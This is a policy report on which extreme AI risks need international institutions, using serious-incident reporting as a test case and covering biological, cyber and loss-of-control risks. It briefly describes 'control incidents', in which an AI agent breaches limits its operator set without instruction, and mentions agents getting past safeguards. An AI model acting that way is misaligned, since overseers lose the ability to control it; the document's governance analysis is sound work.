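# Which extreme AI risks need their own international institutions, tested on the reporting of serious AI incidents

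## Background: extreme risks, international bodies and incident reports

International AI governance covers the agreements, rules and organisations through which states deal with effects of artificial intelligence (AI) that cross their borders. A recurring question is which dangers a state can handle alone or through existing organisations, and which call for a new international body, meaning a standing organisation that several states create and give its own mandate, staff and rules.

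An extreme AI risk is a chance that AI causes mass casualties, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or comparable damage to many countries. Discussion of these risks centres on frontier models, which are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. As more capable models appear, an older one can stop counting as a frontier model without becoming any less dangerous. Many of the worries also concern AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software over many steps with little human direction.

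*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual two-part argument for acting internationally. First, people can use an AI product from another country, and the effects of an accident or misuse can also cross borders, so a state with strict rules remains exposed to models from elsewhere. Economists call such effects cross-border externalities, meaning costs that activity in one country imposes on people in others. Second, AI promises geopolitical advantage, so a government that fears falling behind may regulate lightly.

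None of this shows that the world needs a new organisation. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from a legal research institute, sets out the options. A state can regulate at home and count on the effects abroad, as with export controls on AI chips. States can also apply existing international law to AI as it stands, adapt existing organisations, or create new ones, either modelled on older institutions or designed from scratch. The review concentrates on new institutions, but it also warns that states have lately tended to extend existing norms and bodies instead.

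The experts on the United Nations (UN) High-level Advisory Body on AI shifted in the same direction within a year. In December 2023 the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) called for new coordinating and supervisory functions under "a new organizational structure". Nine months later the body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency that would collect reports, monitor and verify what states do, and enforce rules. The body had found little appetite among member states for an expensive new organisation, and it proposed a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. It added that its conclusion might change if the risks became more acute.

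### What international bodies do

Most international bodies have no inspectors with the power to enter a building, though the term tends to bring them to mind. Five functions matter here, and LawAI's review gives a familiar example of each.

| Function | What the body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Gathers research and sets out what experts agree on | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), known for its climate reports |
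| Set standards | Writes codes for others to adopt | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes standards for food safety and labels |
| Verify compliance | Checks whether states keep their promises | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites |
| Share warnings | Passes news of a danger to other states | The World Health Organization (WHO), which can declare an international health emergency |
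| Coordinate an emergency response | Helps states act together against a disaster | The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, whose field is natural disasters |

A body may have just one of these functions. The IPCC only assesses evidence; its motto is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The Codex Commission sets standards that are recognized worldwide, but it cannot enforce them.

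An international body can also start with a narrow mandate and gain stronger powers later, so the choice of its first function deserves some care. States set up the IAEA in 1957, but its first safeguards document dates from 1961, its leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its stronger verification powers from 1997. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" cite these forty years as a reason to doubt the model, since AI moves much faster.

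It also means that "does AI need a new body?" is too broad a question. One risk might call for only shared warnings, which an existing organisation might already provide well enough, while another might call for verification.

Proposals for international AI institutions cover warnings less often than inspections. Ho and colleagues list eight functions for international AI governance, among them safety research, standards, monitoring of compliance and control of inputs such as chips. Their list, which they describe as non-exhaustive, has no separate entry for warnings or emergencies. LawAI counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions and found that enforcement bodies were especially common, while relatively few proposals were for early warning and emergency response. One reason may be an objection LawAI raises, that an international organisation may coordinate its response to a dangerous system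 already in use too late.

### From hazard to serious incident

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but someone stopped it or it happened to cause no harm. A serious incident is one grave enough to trigger a reporting duty, and the threshold varies between laws.

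An invented case shows how a hazard can lead to a near miss, an incident and then a serious incident. A company sells customers in six countries an AI agent that plans maintenance for electricity grids. The agent only needs to read the state of the network, but the company has also given it the ability to disconnect substations. That ability is a hazard, though nothing has happened yet. One night the agent misreads a work order and sends a command to disconnect a substation that feeds a hospital. An engineer sees the command and cancels it, so this is a near miss. A month later, in a second country, the agent makes the same mistake with nobody watching, and a district loses power for forty minutes. This is an incident because the agent has disrupted critical infrastructure. A serious incident follows in a third country, where the power stays off for six hours and a patient who depends on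 a ventilator at home dies.

The incident counts as serious because of the death. Under the OECD's draft definition, a disruption of infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible" to count, so the loss of power alone would not qualify, since engineers can restore it. Perset and Aranda note, however, that seriousness depends heavily on context, that each jurisdiction may define it differently, and that many small incidents can add up to a serious one.

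The example also shows that a serious incident can be far less severe than an extreme risk. A single death makes an incident serious, while an extreme risk involves mass casualties or something comparable. The OECD separately defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Most incidents reported under any system would be well below that level. Reports of them would help address extreme risks by revealing weaknesses that could do much greater damage elsewhere or in a more capable AI system.

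The definitions differ on near misses. The OECD classes them as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents, along with events that caused harm, and use "hazard" only for a condition of the system itself. The cancelled command in the grid example is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under Wei and Heim's.

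A duty to report "incidents" in the OECD's sense would miss the engineer's discovery, which was the best chance of preventing the death. It could also miss much of the early evidence about loss of control. In a control incident, an AI agent breaches the limits its operator set on it without being instructed to, and it may do so without hurting anyone. But if the definition is very broad, the people who receive the reports must find the important ones among many others.

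### Why incident reporting is a useful test case

If states cannot agree to tell each other about serious AI incidents, they seem unlikely to agree on much else. Under a reporting system, they would share information without having to cap the power of their models, halt a company's training run or keep a technology from their armed forces. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI declined to recommend an international agency, but it did recommend that states voluntarily share significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of their own agencies.

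Every state can also benefit from warnings. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the OECD's proposal for a shared reporting format, argues that governments can use information from abroad to learn from past harms and prevent a repeat. In the grid example, news of the first cancelled command could have led five other countries to withdraw the agent's permission to disconnect substations.

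The gains would not be equal, though. A small number of companies in an even smaller number of states develop most advanced AI, as the UN's advisers observed in 2023. Those states would probably supply much of the technical information about frontier models, and other states would mostly receive it. A disease outbreak can begin anywhere, so every government has a reason to want the others to report. That reciprocity is weaker for frontier AI, but it still exists because a model's failures may first come to light in a country that only uses the model.

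A third reason is that AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that a model may become dangerous after its release, so tests before release cannot settle the matter.

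Records of AI incidents would give negotiators firmer evidence than forecasts do, according to *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's report on a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. The Future Society, a non-profit, links these records to "red lines", meaning agreed limits on what AI developers and users may do. Incidents show that a danger is real, and a pattern of them can show where a limit should be.

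The argument works only for dangers that first appear on a small scale. Some catastrophes might have no useful precursors, and an empty incident record would be falsely reassuring about them. The Future Society acknowledges the related problem that, for the most serious events, responding after harm is detected may be inadequate, however fast the detection.

Reporting may also not be an easy first step, because reports expose failures and secrets. Participants at the London meeting pointed out that a company that discloses an incident risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. An honest account of how an agent got past its safeguards may also reveal what the model can do, how its developer protects it and, where a government is the customer, what the government uses it for. The UN's advisers seem to have expected these difficulties. Their 2023 timetable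 allowed six to twelve months to set up scientific assessment. It placed mechanisms for sharing information, with protection for commercial and national-security secrets, under enforcement and allowed 36 months for them.

So failure of the test would be more informative than success. Success would show that states will exchange information when the burden is moderate, but not whether they would accept limits on their own AI. States might even welcome a reporting system as a substitute for such limits. Failure would be a bad sign for limits too, because any serious check on whether a state respects them also requires disclosure, usually more of it and to foreign inspectors. A government that will not send a short notice after an accident is unlikely to let inspectors into its data centres.

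The cause of a failure would still matter. A reporting system that collapsed because nobody could agree on what to report would prove less than one that collapsed because governments had something to hide, since negotiators can revise the definition of a reportable incident.

### Alert systems and learning systems

Incident reporting can serve two purposes. An alert system warns others in time for them to protect themselves, while a learning system collects many accidents and near misses and looks for their causes. A system that does one of these well may be nearly useless for the other.

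The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986, belongs to the first kind, because neighbouring countries need to know at once when a reactor releases radiation that may reach them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's voluntary programmes belong to the second. Wei and Heim count at least eight, for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others who may have noticed something wrong.

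In the grid example, an alert would go out on the night of the first blackout. It might include the agent's name, what it did, and advice to withdraw its power to disconnect substations. Nobody would yet know why the agent had failed, but waiting to find out would defeat the purpose of the alert. A learning system would work over months. Its analysts would compare the blackouts with dozens of cancelled commands from all six countries, and might find that the agent misreads one kind of work order. A missing report would be a bigger problem for them than a late one, because it could hide the pattern.

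An alert system needs a high reporting threshold, because officials who receive warnings every day soon stop reading them. But a learning system does better with a low threshold, because near misses are among its most useful reports.

Proposals for reporting AI incidents often don't say what the reports are for. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted states to share information about incidents at a policy dialogue held twice a year. Governments could learn from such a meeting, but they could hardly rely on it for a warning. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news reports, is also better suited to learning than to warning. Wei and Heim leave emergencies aside and distinguish learning from accountability, by which they mean making those responsible answer for past harm. They explain that one system can rarely do both, because people stop volunteering reports when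 they may be fined.

The two kinds of system also require different things from states. Companies or national regulators could do much of the learning on their own, using reports with names removed, and share the results later. An alert about a danger in several countries requires a contact point in each government that is staffed at all hours, and officials with the authority to act on an incomplete report from a foreign state, possibly a rival.

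## How to decide whether a risk needs an international body

Every arrangement between states has drawbacks. A contact point open around the clock costs money, for example, and an official who must act on a foreign warning gives up some freedom to decide alone. A risk should therefore pass a three-question test before governments build an institution around it. Does the risk need cooperation between states? If so, does that cooperation need a standing body? And if it does, must that body be new?

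The order of the questions matters because anyone who starts by designing an "IAEA for AI" assumes that states must cooperate and that they need an organisation to do it.

### Does the risk need cooperation between states?

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) observe that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every AI issue needs it. They use four factors to find the issues that do: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability.

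Harms that cross borders range from the ordinary to the catastrophic. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an ordinary case, in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives patients wrong information, local courts know whom to hold responsible in their own country, but the law is unsettled on what the American developer owes. The most extreme cases are catastrophes whose consequences no single state could regulate or repair.

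Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules. *AI regulation*, a study of how companies and governments respond to each other, models this as a simple game. A government regulates, and companies either adapt their products or look for a way around the rules. The government then either tolerates some evasion or tries to extend its rules beyond its borders. It can also cooperate with other governments to adopt the same rules, so that companies gain nothing by moving between their countries.

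States differ in how well they can govern AI. A state may have millions of people using a frontier model but no staff who can test it. With shared evaluations, it would not have to trust the developer or build its own laboratory.

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules and technical systems to work together. *Position* (2026), which argues for common technical protocols, points out that one country may class an AI system as low risk while another country classes it as high risk, so the developer has to pay for two assessments. Differences in classification would also hamper incident reporting. In the grid example, if six regulators classified the same blackout in six ways, they could not easily add up their cases.

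Dennis and colleagues applied the four factors to nine policy areas, and the results fall into two groups.

| Policy area | What it covers | Benefit of international governance |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Rules for companies that supply computing power for AI | Strong |
| Content provenance | Ways to trace where a text, image or recording came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it fails | Strong |
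| Incident monitoring | Collecting and following up cases of harm | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding and reducing dangers | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protection of personal data | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who can obtain advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups of people | Lower or mixed |

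*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, recommends national rules or a lighter form of international governance for the four weaker areas. The ratings reflect how much states gain by acting together, not how dangerous a subject is. A strong rating also does not mean that an area needs an organisation. Incident monitoring passes the first question of the test, but it might need only a common reporting form.

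The four factors apply to everyday AI policy as well as to catastrophes. Extreme risks have further features, such as irreversibility, that strengthen the case for cooperation and make it harder to assess. Legal systems deal with most accidents afterwards, through compensation, and Tran looks at funds for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as possible models for AI. No fund can compensate people for a lasting loss of control over AI, so states would have to cooperate before it happened.

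Speed matters too. Tran borrows a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly that sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone has to respond. Environmental decline is complex but slow, while a global financial crisis is complex and fast. In a fast crisis, governments are tempted to act alone, even though the damage from uncoordinated action soon becomes obvious. They can hardly negotiate how to share information during the crisis.

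There are also few past cases to learn from. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper from 2020, notes that serious pandemics are too rare to support statistically significant conclusions, which left theory and experiments as the best guide. There is even less evidence about AI catastrophes. Tran describes both their probability and severity as indeterminate, but any estimate of what states would gain by preventing one needs a probability.

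### When states will pay for safety

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.1% of $20 trillion, or $20 billion a year, which is twice the cost. But no world government exists to buy the safeguard. If the most exposed country would bear 25% of the loss, it gains $5 billion a year, so it will not pay $10 billion alone. Three countries that would together bear 60% of the loss gain $12 billion a year, so they come out $2 billion ahead if they pay for the safeguard together, even if nobody else contributes.

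Economists call this kind of safety a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. The economist Scott Barrett gives the general condition in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Call the cost C, and the benefits to each country B₁, B₂ and so on, starting with the largest. If B₁ is greater than C, one country will probably pay for everyone. The difficult case is

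B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ > C > B₁,

where the good is worth its price to the world but not to any single country. In the example, the three amounts are $20 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion. Barrett thinks that countries will often manage to supply such a good if it is all-or-nothing, but they have to coordinate their contributions. European states did so when they built the CERN particle physics laboratory.

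Cooperation therefore need not be universal, and a small group may even be more stable than a large one. Suppose the three countries would bear 25%, 17.5% and 17.5% of the loss and divide the cost in the same proportions. If one left, the other two would gain at most $8.5 billion from the safeguard, which is less than the cost, so they would stop paying as well. None of the three can therefore leave and enjoy the safeguard for free. Now suppose a fourth country joins, with 10% of the exposure. Each country pays less, but either of the 17.5% countries could now leave and still be protected, because the remaining three would gain $10.5 billion, which is more than the cost, and would keep paying. The newcomer could do the same.

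Another reason Barrett expects trouble in large groups is that the threat of punishment for leaving becomes harder to believe as the group grows. Members stay in an agreement if that threat is both severe and believable, but in a larger group the others lose more by withholding the public good to punish one deserter. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, other countries went ahead with it anyway.

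A very exposed state might not need partners. If it bore 55% of the loss, it would gain $11 billion and so would pay the whole bill itself. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privileged group" for states with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. The paper suggests that great powers might provide some AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests, but warns that acting separately could intensify a race between them.

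That warning points to a weakness in the arithmetic, which assumes that the burden of a safeguard is fixed. For a leading AI power, much of that burden may come from falling behind a rival, and that depends on whether the rival is cautious too. A group with 60% of the exposure could still break up if the missing 40% included a leading developer.

### Total effort, best effort and the weakest member

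A small group of countries can protect the world from a risk only if its own actions are enough. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short essay for the magazine *Resources*, Barrett separates public goods by how countries' contributions combine. Protecting the climate depends on total effort, because only the sum of all emissions matters. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, which one country could make alone. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country with the weakest control of the disease. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around him, the disease would have survived despite everything other countries had done.

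AI safety includes goods of all these types. A single laboratory might discover a reliable way to keep agents within their limits, and everyone else could copy it. Even then, each capable state would rather that another one paid, as Anomaly (2009) points out in a *Book Review* of Barrett's work. A system for learning from incidents depends on total effort, since every report adds a little to what analysts know. An alert may need only one candid government, but if only one government knows of the danger, everyone depends on that government.

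Preventing disasters at AI developers looks most like the smallpox case. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If one developer cuts its own chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls only to 8.7%. If all ten do the same, it falls to 1.0%. If nine do so and one does not, it is 1.9%, and the one holdout accounts for more than half of that risk.

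The example only partly resembles smallpox. Countries could not safely stop vaccinating until the disease was gone everywhere, so they had to keep paying for vaccines even when eradication was almost complete. In the example, each developer that improves lowers the yearly risk by a little under one percentage point, whatever the others do. If seven of the ten improve, the risk falls to 3.6%. A partial agreement can therefore be useful, as long as it does not make the holdouts more dangerous.

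Regulatory arbitrage could make holdouts more dangerous. If nine developers become safer but the riskiest projects move to the tenth, raising its yearly chance of a disaster to 10%, the overall yearly chance is 10.8%, higher than before the nine became safer. An agreement among a few states has to address this movement of projects, perhaps by denying the holdout computing power or customers.

The number of organisations that could do the harm also matters. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe how researchers at a small drug company used AI to look for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. An agreement among the home countries of ten large developers would do little about a danger that any small company could create.

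### Does the cooperation need a standing body?

States can cooperate without an organisation by signing a treaty, accepting the results of each other's safety tests, or adopting the same technical standard. Sometimes an agreement's success depends mostly on its terms. Barrett contrasts the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with the failure of the Kyoto Protocol. In Anomaly's summary, once enough countries had joined, Montreal imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply, while Kyoto set limits for only 38 wealthy countries and gave more than 150 others a reason to free-ride. Anomaly adds that the Montreal states also had an easier task, because cheap substitutes existed for the banned chemicals.

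A standing body is more useful when the work is continuous, as with a warning service, or when rivals need a neutral party to hold their secrets or check their claims. It also helps when rules have to change more often than diplomats can meet. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) covers most of the arguments about whether those advantages outweigh the drawbacks. It compares governance under a single umbrella organisation with governance by many separate ones, and treats the choice as a matter of degree. For example, trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of agreements.

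Power and efficiency are two reasons to prefer a central body. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance is split among many treaties and bodies, which lack that authority and can work against each other. For decades the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Separate forums also require more travel, reports and secretariats, and poorer states struggle to take part in them all.

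A drawback of creating an international body is delay. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be slow as well, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and private companies know things that governments don't.

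A single body built for stability may also fail to adapt when the problem changes, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s when it tried to reform its own procedures. Lobbyists can also concentrate on a single body, although scattered institutions can be lobbied too, since powerful interests can afford to send people to every meeting.

A central body can also leave less room to experiment with policy. If all countries adopted a single rule for AI early, they would have no other policies to compare it with. When several institutions try different policies, each can copy what works elsewhere, and they may eventually merge. The WTO, for example, grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many regional and bilateral treaties, though this took decades.

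Loss of sovereignty is probably the hardest drawback to measure. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett observes that peoples and governments want very different things, so any collective decision favours some of them over others. States therefore join only the agreements that suit them, and negotiators respond by asking for less. Cihon and colleagues cite the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, whose drafters kept legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later withdrew anyway. A central AI body would face the same choice between strict rules for a few states and weak rules for many.

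With a patchwork, states can also pick the forum they like best. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners also won a treaty banning landmines by moving the issue out of a stalled forum.

These cases, mostly from trade and the environment, are illustrations, so we cannot infer from them how often central bodies succeed. Cihon and colleagues also concede that the big economic institutions had American support from the start and may simply have expressed American power. If so, we can learn little from the WTO's record about what a central AI body could do without a similarly powerful backer.

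### Must the body be new?

An existing organisation is enough if it has the right members, a mandate that can cover the task, people who understand the technology, and fast enough procedures. One that lacks any one of these may still be worth reforming. States may also need only to copy a tool that an older body invented. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) matches gaps in AI governance with such models, including the IAEA's scale for rating nuclear events and the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty under which police forces share evidence. States could agree on a severity scale for AI incidents without asking the IAEA to run it or setting up their own agency.

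The case against relying on existing organisations is that none has made substantial progress on global AI governance, according to Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-policy institute. It argues that none yet seems suited to managing a global AI crisis, that most lack the means to constrain states and companies, and that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology.

The governments that refuse to let the UN overrule them would also be members of any new organisation, and they would probably refuse it the same powers. Weak enforcement is therefore a poor reason to create one. A better reason is that the UN is too slow or lacks technical skill, because a new body could hire different people and adopt faster procedures.

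Cihon and colleagues warn that creating a new organisation can draw scarce political attention away from bodies with long experience. They worry most about a badly designed institution that survives without achieving anything and blocks better attempts, an outcome they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". In 2020 they advised governments to monitor the existing institutions before replacing them, and to ask whether they contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to.

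Six years later, observers still disagree about the answer. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, which fill some of the gaps. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate efforts to align AI rules, and predicts that a loose network will remain the main mechanism, as in finance and food safety. Chatham House sees much the same situation as a deadlock. Both could be right about different tasks, because a network can bring technical standards closer together over several years but can't be relied on to pass on a warning the same night.

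### Where the test does not decide

The public-goods calculation depends most on its least certain number, which is how much the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of disaster. If the cut is less than 0.05 percentage points, the safeguard costs the world more than it saves, and nobody should buy it. If the cut is more than 0.2 points, the country with a quarter of the exposure gains over $10 billion, so it will pay for the safeguard by itself. States have to cooperate only if the cut is between those values. They differ by a factor of four, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. Two honest governments could therefore disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the risk passes even the first question.

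Sometimes the reasons for cooperating are also reasons for secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures also make AI more capable, or work only with very capable AI. A state that shared such a measure might protect everyone from accidents but also strengthen a military rival. Large cross-border externalities are a reason to share it, but the test gives no way to weigh them against the loss of a military advantage.

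Even if a risk passes all three questions, there may be no prospect of agreement. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, accepts that many harms of advanced AI would be best prevented internationally, but is sceptical of plans to create institutions before the powerful systems exist. Leicht cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. States signed it only when an arms race was well under way, and it halted the race for a time. Chatham House considers coordination close to impossible at present, and advises states and companies to prepare for what they could agree on after a crisis.

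That may be politically realistic, but it works only if the world can recover from the first crisis. If the first crisis were an irreversible catastrophe, governments would become willing to act only after it was too late.

In doubtful cases, governments can limit the harm from a mistake by keeping the institution flexible. Cihon and colleagues list several ways to do this: regular renegotiation, a mandate that grows one part at a time, and clauses that end the arrangement unless its members renew it. For example, states could begin with a small secretariat that passes on warnings, then decide after five years whether to close it or give it more to do. But governments may be reluctant to share secrets with an office that might soon close.

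## Which extreme AI risks meet the test

Most of the recent lists of extreme AI risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, AI-enabled cyberattack and loss of human control over AI agents. Only some include mass manipulation and military escalation, and few include concentration of power through AI. All six are worth testing, because the number of lists that include a risk doesn't show whether it needs cooperation or already has an organisation that can deal with it.

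### How others drew the list

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest review of the evidence. Governments began the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its subjects include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, but it has no chapter on military escalation or concentration of power. Its evidence ends in December 2025, before most of the events described below.

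The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, has a similar list. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, from the same year, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its list is broader, with mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations as well as engineered pandemics, manipulation and the difficulty of controlling AI.

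In July 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, published a plan in Geneva for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. GCSP, the security-policy centre that hosted the launch, stresses in *The essential convergence* (2026) that the views are the authors' own. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the plan covers cyber escalation, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. It has five parts: an accord on unacceptable uses, common standards, an exchange for incident reports, an insurance facility, and a "two-key" rule requiring both the developer and an independent overseer to approve any release of the most dangerous scientific models.

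*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, divides AI governance into three layers. A binding agreement would cover only loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as test methods and formats for incident reports. Each state would decide everything else for itself, including rules on content. Stauffacher bases this division on banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, when states agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system.

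The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. The EU code sets out what companies should assess, so it favours dangers they can look for in a single model. Nobody can test a model for "too much power in too few hands". Stauffacher wants a treaty that rivals could sign, and so leaves out content because societies have different values about it.

### Help with biological or chemical weapons

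A dangerous engineered disease could spread from any country to most of the world. A chemical attack would mainly harm people nearby, but the AI model that helped the attacker might come from another continent. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, which lets anyone run a copy. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall a model released this way and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Every country's safety therefore depends partly on the least careful developer of a sufficiently capable model.

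The evidence that a chatbot could help someone make a weapon is strongest for the early steps. Models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. But an attacker also needs materials, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much of a barrier that still is.

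*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model can pass a test of dangerous knowledge without being dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a beginner to a weapon. Righetti argues that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect. For models that pass, Righetti suggests looking for evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts.

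Separate treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants to check what states have declared. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, only a small support unit in Geneva. Negotiators spent years on a system for checking compliance, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. A state that suspects another of violating the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

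Neither treaty gives anyone the job of examining AI models, and inspectors at a chemical plant would learn nothing about what a model can explain to its users. But states plainly need to cooperate, and the work never ends, so it does call for standing bodies. The case for a new AI organisation is weak, because the most serious gap is the lack of biological inspectors, which predates chatbots by decades and which an AI agency would not fill. States could give the biological convention more staff and have their national AI institutes share test results with both treaty bodies. It is a fair objection that reform of that convention has long been stuck, but the governments that blocked it would also have to approve any replacement.

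### AI-enabled cyberattack

Countries run much of the same software, so a flaw that lets an attacker into a hospital in one country often exists in hospitals elsewhere. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites figures from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents between July 2023 and June 2024. Only 322 of them, about 3%, affected several member states. But that share is based only on where the victims were, and the attackers may often have been abroad in the other 97%.

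AI-enabled cyberattacks have more recent evidence behind them than any other risk on the list. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to Bengio and colleagues. In an open letter in August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

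Government agencies have given much the same warnings as companies that sell both AI and protection against it, which have an interest in giving them. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement that put the timeline at months rather than years. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, so it remains unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

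The Budapest Convention on cybercrime covers part of the problem. Each member must keep a contact point open at all hours, so that police can quickly secure evidence held abroad. This network has much of what an alert system would need, but it exists to investigate crimes. The convention offers little help when a government ordered the attack, and neither Russia nor China has joined. A UN cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi in 2025, could bring in more states, but it also focuses on crime.

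Countries therefore need to cooperate against cyberattacks, and they need permanent staff to handle warnings at any hour. A new organisation seems unnecessary, because national cyber agencies already have the staff and exchange warnings. Their weakness is that they share the most sensitive warnings only with governments they trust.

### The cryptography weaknesses of 2026

A discovery in late 2026 strained this arrangement. Cryptography keeps payments, passwords and messages private, and most of the world relies on the same few methods, so a weakness in the mathematics of one of them affects people everywhere at once.

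In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found with an AI model, neither of which affected any system in use. The companies kept other, more serious findings private. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer, that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

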